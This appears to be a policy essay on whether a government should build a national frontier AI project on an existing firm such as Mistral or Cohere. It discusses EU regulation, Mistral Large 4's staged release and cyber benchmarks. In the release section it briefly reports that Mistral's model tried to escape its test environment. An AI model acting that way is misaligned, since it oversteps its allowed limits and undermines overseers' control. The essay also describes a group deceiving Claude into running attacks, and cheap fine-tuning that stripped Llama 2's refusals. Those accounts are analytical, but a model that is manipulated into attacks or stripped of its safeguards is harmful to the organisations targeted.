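The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define their own levels of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model, and have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to reduce risk, so Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen.

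Fines under the AI Act are small compared with the cost of a national project. They can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even if Mistral reached its target of $1 billion in turnover, its maximum fine would be about $30 million, the price of 500 chips. The Commission can also order a model off the market, but that wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

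Finding safety and security staff is harder than writing a safety framework. METR (2025) has published a framework that a developer can adapt, with sections on model reports, responsibility for risk and readiness for incidents. The November version (METR, 2025) adds California's requirements and a process for deciding whether to proceed. Watching agents around the clock takes about five people for every seat, and a firm needs other people to write the tests and secure the network. It is difficult to establish from outside how many people each candidate employs on this work.

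Few outside ratings cover the candidates. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded the leading American and some Chinese laboratories in 2025 but none of the likely hosts. SaferAI gave Mistral close to zero out of five in October 2024. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI published a red-team study, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, of two of Mistral's image-reading models. It found them 60 times more prone to produce child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear information, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025). Enkrypt AI sells protection against such failures, and Mistral has since replaced both models.

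Government institutes could fill some of the gap. Canada's AI Safety Institute already works with Cohere, and South Korea has had its own institute since November 2024. A host could also ask foreign institutes for help, since the British and American ones tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch.

### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral released Large 4 in stages. From 6 October the public could use a preview on Mistral's own servers, where the company monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests. According to Journal du Net, selected security companies and state authorities got a private version with fewer safeguards so they could test its hacking ability more deeply. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training.

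During testing, Mistral's model tried to go beyond its test environment. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, told Reuters that software had contained the attempts, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that the company had expected them. Mistral deserves credit for disclosing the attempts, but OpenAI also believed its environment was isolated, and Mistral doesn't appear to have published the logs that would let others check that the attempts were contained.

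Punto Informatico reported that Mistral would publish the weights once the safety tests were finished. But Mistral had set the publication date, 27 October, when it opened the preview, so it evidently did not expect the tests to change its plans. Three weeks is also a short time for testing, and the model was still changing during the tests.

Artificial Analysis did some of the testing independently, running the preview through its Cyber Index, which averages three tests of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws. Tom's Hardware reports the results.

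| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Large 4 beat the two American models only because those models declined many CyberGym tasks. If Astra had matched Mistral there, its index would have been 61. The zero still matters to a defender who needs the work done. According to ITPro, Mistral argues that defending software often starts with proving a flaw is real, which closed models' filters can block. The released version scored 51, so the extra training barely changed this result.

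The company also says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, more than any other open model it compared. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that this is Mistral's own average over three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. At that rate, about one malicious request in 29 gets through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

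Models cannot easily refuse attackers while helping defenders, because both often ask for the same thing. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Claude that the work was defensive testing, then used it against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. An attacker could try the same deception on Large 4.

The refusal rate also applies only to the model as Mistral trained it. A downloaded copy lacks the safeguards on Mistral's servers, and users can retrain it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for under $200. Large 4 would cost more to retrain, but still very little for a criminal group. In August Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open classifier that screens requests. It helps an honest company running its own copy, but an attacker would leave it out.

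Governments and corporate users tested Large 4 before Mistral released the weights, and their testing helped improve its performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, which sounds at least partly like product testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is examining open and closed models to understand their hacking abilities, and Orange Cyberdefense has a specialised variant. No government institute appears to have published an assessment of Large 4 like the one of Kimi K3, and Mistral's public statements about the tests mostly concern hacking, not biological or chemical weapons.

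Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It doesn't state in its documents whether the model counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, although the compute used to train it probably exceeds the Act's threshold. If the model does count, the Act's lighter rules for open models don't apply to it.

The staged release was still better than publishing the weights on the first day, and a host could use the same method. It is less reassuring that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said American executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity were self-serving. He may be right about their motives, but a host's chief executive would have to pay for tests of those risks.

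### If the state forbids publication

Suppose Mistral hosts a national project and trains a model that writes working browser exploits as often as the best American models. Mistral wants to publish the weights as usual, but the French government judges them too dangerous to release.

Mistral would argue that only publishing a model guarantees access without relying on anyone's promise. Stock told Journal du Net that cutting people off becomes much harder once copies are all over the internet. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said customers had complained that they could not use closed models to defend themselves. According to Clubic, Google has limited Gemini 4 Argon to chosen security experts, and Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 for verified organisations. Publication would also protect France's partners, because if Paris kept the only copy, a German ministry would depend on the French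 government much as both now depend on Washington.

The guarantee has limits. Large 4 needs four to eight data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $240,000 to $480,000 at the price Mistral paid for its latest ones. A large hospital could afford that, but a small town probably couldn't. The published copy would also become outdated if the project stopped releasing new versions.

The case against open release is that nobody can take a model back. After the June directive, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every user, which would be impossible with downloaded copies. Anthropic also caught the Chinese group because the attack ran through its own service. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen the attack. Stock himself says that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access".

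The harm from publishing a model depends on what attackers can already get. Xiaomi's open model scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, so publishing Large 4 probably gave attackers little new. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But a national project aims to outperform the available open models, and the more it succeeds, the weaker this argument for publishing becomes. A model far ahead of the open ones at writing exploits should stay unpublished, at least at first.

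The government and the host could agree in advance on when the host may publish a model. A state institute would test each model with its safeguards off and compare it with the best open model of the day. If the new model were not clearly more dangerous, the host could publish it. Otherwise the host would wait until open models caught up. In hacking, this has recently taken four to seven months. In the meantime, vetted defenders would have access, and partner governments would hold copies on their own secure machines. Each extra copy is another target for thieves, so the partners would have to accept a common standard of protection.

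Mistral could tolerate such a delay. It kept its first Large model closed in 2024, it earns money from hosting and engineering, and the licence for Large 4 requires anyone who resells the model as a service to make a deal with Mistral. It would lose some customers who chose its models because nobody could switch them off, and perhaps some researchers who joined to publish their work, so the state should expect to pay for the delay. Cohere would have less trouble, since many of its customers already run its models privately under contract. The public never gets those weights, though a careless customer could still leak them.

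## Whether an existing firm should host a national frontier project

A government could write all these safeguards into a contract and still choose the wrong host, or start a project it doesn't need. The argument for using a firm such as Mistral or Cohere rests on four claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The country needs a frontier model of its own.
2. Teams that have trained large models are scarce.
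3. Such a team would improve faster with more compute than the state could build a new one.
4. State backing need not spoil the firm.

### Testing the four claims

The June 2026 directive is the best evidence that a country needs its own model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny access in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe spend billions building Galileo. They think American assurances about AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private firms that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

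Galileo also shows why frontier AI would be harder to copy than GPS. Europe approved Galileo in 2002 and began offering services in 2016, while GPS kept working. A navigation satellite does much the same job for a decade, but a frontier model falls behind within months and its successor costs far more. A country that needs access to frontier models may not need to own one.

The evidence that experienced teams are scarce is stronger. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) counts 184 projects, 21 of which train a model from scratch. About two thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), so about seven have 70 billion or more. The index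 probably misses models that firms paid for themselves, such as Mistral Large 4, but there are few of those too.

Most people with the scarce skills work for American laboratories, not for the candidate hosts. A government could try to hire them directly, much as Xiaomi recruited from DeepSeek.

*Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, a post on the blog Letters from Prometheus, makes the bluntest case for giving an existing team more chips. It calls for Europe to build the world's largest data centre for Mistral, and predicts that the 1.4 GW campus planned near Paris will be only medium-sized when it reaches full capacity in 2030. Mistral's record lends the case some support, since the company roughly tripled its training compute between Large 3 and Large 4 and produced a much bigger model without an obvious failure.

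The strongest counterexample to the case for an existing firm is xAI, which released Grok 4, trained with far more compute than Mistral's Large 4, about two years after its founding. Two hypothetical cases, both assuming that Mistral stays seven months behind the frontier, show that the better choice depends on when the government expects to need the model. In the first, a new company releases its first model after a year, twelve months behind the frontier, and then gains six months on it each year, so it passes Mistral before the end of its second year. In the second, it releases its first model after two years, eighteen months behind, and then gains four months a year, so it passes Mistral nearly five years after its founding. In both cases, Mistral is the better protection against a cutoff next year.

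The claim about state backing is the least tested. Mistral has had a French state investor since its first funding round and has made the best model outside the United States and China. But the state's shareholding is small, so Mistral offers little evidence of what happens when ministers put in billions and expect results before an election. In South Korea, where the state chose the winners, officials eliminated the team whose model scored highest on the outside index. A firm can reduce the risk by agreeing on the state's powers before it takes the money.

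### Leicht's new company

Leicht would start with a group of governments, because he thinks no single country could pay for the project or resist American pressure. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to join first. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, though he doubts they would reliably accept while they need American security guarantees. Members couldn't withdraw most of the money, staff and data centre access they committed. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at a tier below the members, without full voting rights.

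The members would then create a new company led by about seven founders, chosen for their research judgement and ability to build a large organisation. Below the founders, the company would be organised like an American laboratory, since Leicht sees no other structure that has produced frontier models. It would buy teams, data and intellectual property from Mistral, Cohere and narrower developers such as the speech-model developer ElevenLabs, but would not keep those firms' structures.

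Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior political figure with a staff of AI policy experts. The czars would explain the project to their governments and tell the company when it neared a limit the governments wouldn't move. They would stay out of technical work so that bureaucracy didn't slow the research. Leicht doesn't give them the power to stop a training run, but after the break-in at Hugging Face the governments would probably want someone to have it.

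The public would own the company at first and could sell part of it later, an arrangement Leicht compares to Airbus. A government that left early would lose what it had put in.

He gives two reasons for not building on the existing firms. He considers them a poor model to copy because they have never come close to the frontier. He also thinks top researchers regard them as failures and wouldn't join a project built on one: "the legacy brands of middle power AI have lost their credibility."

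The coalition may be harder to assemble than the company. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Japan and South Korea were early members of Pax Silica, Washington's own initiative for secure AI supply chains. The EU followed in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. So the intended core of Leicht's coalition had joined an American-led scheme within weeks of the directive that was supposed to push it away from the US.

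### What Mistral Large 4 changes

Leicht wrote in June, nearly four months before Mistral released Large 4, but he is still right that Mistral hasn't reached the frontier. Large 4 scored less than half as much as Google's best model in November.

Large 4 weakens his explanation, however. He treats the failure to reach parity as evidence against the firms themselves, but Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, so a shortage of chips could explain much of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because Z.ai got a higher score from what was almost certainly a smaller run. Large 4 also doesn't strengthen the case for Cohere, whose Command A+ scores far lower.

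Leicht offers no figures for his claim about recruitment, and the public evidence consists of a handful of moves in both directions. A government could test the claim fairly cheaply by asking thirty senior researchers from its own country who now work at American laboratories whether they would work for Mistral, a new company, or neither.

His own essay shows a risk of starting a new company. He wants to pay senior researchers on the terms Meta offered when it built its Superintelligence Lab, but he also describes that lab as troubled by "internal melodrama". Meta had new leaders, paid well and had plenty of chips, but still struggled to build a settled team. Dissolving Mistral would mean taking that risk with a team that already works.

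Mistral's researchers would probably work in either design, so the two differ mainly in who leads, who owns the shares and whether the firm keeps its other customers. Ownership is the best argument for a new company. Canadian and Australian taxpayers have little reason to put billions into a French firm whose largest shareholder is ASML and which has promised thousands of its next chips to Microsoft. If France alone paid for a modest project, that objection would mostly disappear, and dissolving the firm would delay the work for little gain.

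### Public laboratories on the model of CERN or Airbus

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a public alternative. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has set out a detailed version in two reports. *EU needs a CERN moment* estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which it says no single European company or country could afford. The proposed laboratory would mix public and private money. *Building CERN for AI* takes ARPA, the American defence research agency, as the starting point for the laboratory's internal organisation, because ARPA's programme managers have unusual freedom to start and stop projects.

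The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* puts the hardware at about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, on at most five linked campuses. Each superchip contains two Blackwell processors, so the total is 400,000 Blackwells, about an eighth of what Leicht wants. They would cost around €29 billion at the price Bernstein's analysts gave, which leaves little for staff and electricity. The think tank chose the number to match leading companies by 2026. That was a fair estimate, since Woodward and Rogoyski's paper puts xAI's Colossus 2 at some 550,000 chips, but a laboratory starting now would need more.

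In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and his colleague Morten Irgens call for one research centre with CERN's independence and stable funding, and warn against relabelling smaller schemes as CERN. Their worry is justified, because European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "replicate the success of CERN" when she announced the gigafactories, which are data centres for rent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, the Commission chose a proposal called EUROPA in June 2026 to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. By comparison, Mistral Large 4 has over a trillion parameters.

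Even a properly funded laboratory would resemble CERN only in part. CERN's physicists use the same machine for decades, publish what they find and do not have to win customers. A frontier laboratory replaces its chips every few years, may have to keep its best models secret, and employs people whom rivals would pay millions to hire. CERN's way of working suits research on AI safety or new training methods better than a race to release models.

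Airbus is a closer match because it had to sell its products against an American leader. Public AI (2025), an organisation promoting an "Airbus for AI", proposes a multilateral laboratory "for the rest of the world". Chatham House, the London think tank, says such joint projects could exist alongside national champions, and names Mistral and Cohere as possible champions.

Airbus's history supports using existing firms more than Leicht's comparison suggests. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970 as a partnership and kept their own factories and staff, and it became a single company only in 2001. But Airbus could build wings in one factory and fuselages in another, while a pre-training run needs one team working on one machine. Mistral and Cohere could more easily divide data preparation, practice environments for post-training and safety tests between them. Airbus also took about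 three decades to catch up with Boeing, and it could sell the same aircraft design for most of that time.

Cohere, with its German merger and its Canadian and German state shareholders, is already the nearest thing to a small Airbus for AI.

### The case for no project at all

Woodward and Rogoyski think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They would spend the money on several cheaper protections instead.

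| Protection | What the state would do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Agree published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies with Washington | Diplomatic effort |
| Domestic inference | Store open models at home, with enough chips to run them for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Fine-tune open models for local languages and uses | Under $10 million each |
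| Testing and skills | Employ people who can judge and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also recommend that countries pool computing power, and that critical organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and regularly practise switching to a model stored in their own country. Together, these measures would cost far less than even a modest follower project.

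Negotiated access is the weakest of these protections. Neither Britain nor the EU got what it asked for after the June directive. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves explain Galileo by saying that such assurances are never fully credible. They would reply that American developers increasingly depend on foreign revenue, which gives allies some leverage, but they concede that this didn't stop the directive.

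Domestic inference is more dependable, but it needs more hardware than one might expect. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At the price Mistral paid for its latest chips, one copy would cost about $4 million and could serve only a limited number of people at once. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can't stockpile inference as it stockpiles oil, so it needs the chips in place before an emergency.

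A supercomputer planned for India is an example of pooling. G42 and MBZUAI of the UAE are supplying it jointly with the American chipmaker Cerebras, using Emirati capital, and Indian rules will govern the data. Joshi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, calls this "managed interdependence" and considers full sovereignty out of reach for even the most capable middle powers. If the machine's 8 exaflops refer to 16-bit arithmetic, it will match about 3,200 Blackwell chips at peak speed, fewer than Mistral used for Large 4. It will help Indian researchers but won't enable them to train a frontier model.

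Interdependence has a price. By Joshi's account, the UAE's turn away from Chinese technology after 2023 left it more reliant on Washington.

CNAS finds that most of the sovereign projects it tracks depend on American suppliers. More than three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

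That conclusion is slightly too strong. A data centre full of Nvidia chips can still serve a stored model after the United States has cut off access to Claude, as long as Washington allows the data centre to keep running. A government has months to react if chip deliveries stop, whereas the June directive took effect at once. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has also risen since April, from 31% to 37%.

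The case against a project is strongest for countries that would start with almost nothing, and Woodward and Rogoyski work out their budget for such countries. France and Canada already have developers with hundreds of staff and billions in private funding. Their governments are deciding whether to build on these developers, and a fast follower is the most affordable way to do that.

### The fast follower and Leicht's dilemma

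Leicht accepts that having a fast follower at home is pleasant. It weakens American developers' bargaining power a little, and companies can train it on private data without showing anyone their methods. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, but he argues against a large state project to create one:

- If Washington locks up the best models and they become essential to security and the economy, a second-rate model is no consolation.
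- If Washington doesn't lock them up, importing them is cheaper.

Several cases lie between those two, and a government can't know in advance which it will face. In the table, the home developer is seven months behind the frontier.

| What happens | What a country without a developer has | What a home developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| The US withholds its newest models for a few weeks | Slightly older American models | Almost nothing |
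| The US withholds all new models indefinitely | American models that stop improving | More each month, once it has passed them |
| The US sells access in return for concessions | Access on American terms | A stronger position in the negotiations |
| Access is open, but some data can't leave the country | Open models on its own machines | Control of the training data and future versions |
| American access and new Chinese open models both stop | Ageing copies | The only new models |
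| The US also stops selling chips | The chips it already has | Slower progress, and less each year |

The dilemma no longer holds if the freeze is indefinite. Suppose Washington stops exporting new models when the best one on sale abroad is four months behind the frontier, and the home developer's model is three months behind that one. If the home developer keeps up its previous pace, it passes the frozen model after three months and is nine months ahead of it after a year. If losing American models and coding agents halved its pace, it would need six months to catch up and would be only three months ahead after a year, so its model would still be useful, but far less so.

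Some governments already need AI for data that can't leave the country. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the national model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. But Ticino could have run either model on its own machines, so the example supports open models in general more than a national one.

Leicht's argument is stronger for cyber defence, given how far Kimi K3 trailed on full exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski call such capability "a floor, not parity". A trailing model would still handle much of the routine work, such as reading logs and deciding which flaws to fix first.

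A domestic model that trails the frontier would compete mainly with Chinese models that anyone can download. The best of these score higher than Large 4, and a government would pay only for the chips and staff to run them. But their developers may stop releasing new versions, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A domestic model is therefore mainly insurance against losing access to both American models and new Chinese ones.

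Lawfare has published a proposal for a cheaper version of this insurance, called "AI latency". A permanent national team, which in France might be Mistral, would practise distilling and adapting the best open models without trying to reach the frontier. If the supply of new models stopped, the country would have people who could keep improving the ones it had. But a team that had only adapted models might not be able to pre-train a new one.

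Full insurance is worth more to a larger economy. A follower with 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion a year. At a 5% chance of losing both sources in a given year, the project would pay for itself only if each year without them cost the economy more than $60 billion. That is nearly 3% of Canada's annual output but about 0.3% of the EU's, so the project is much easier to justify for a group of countries than for one of them.
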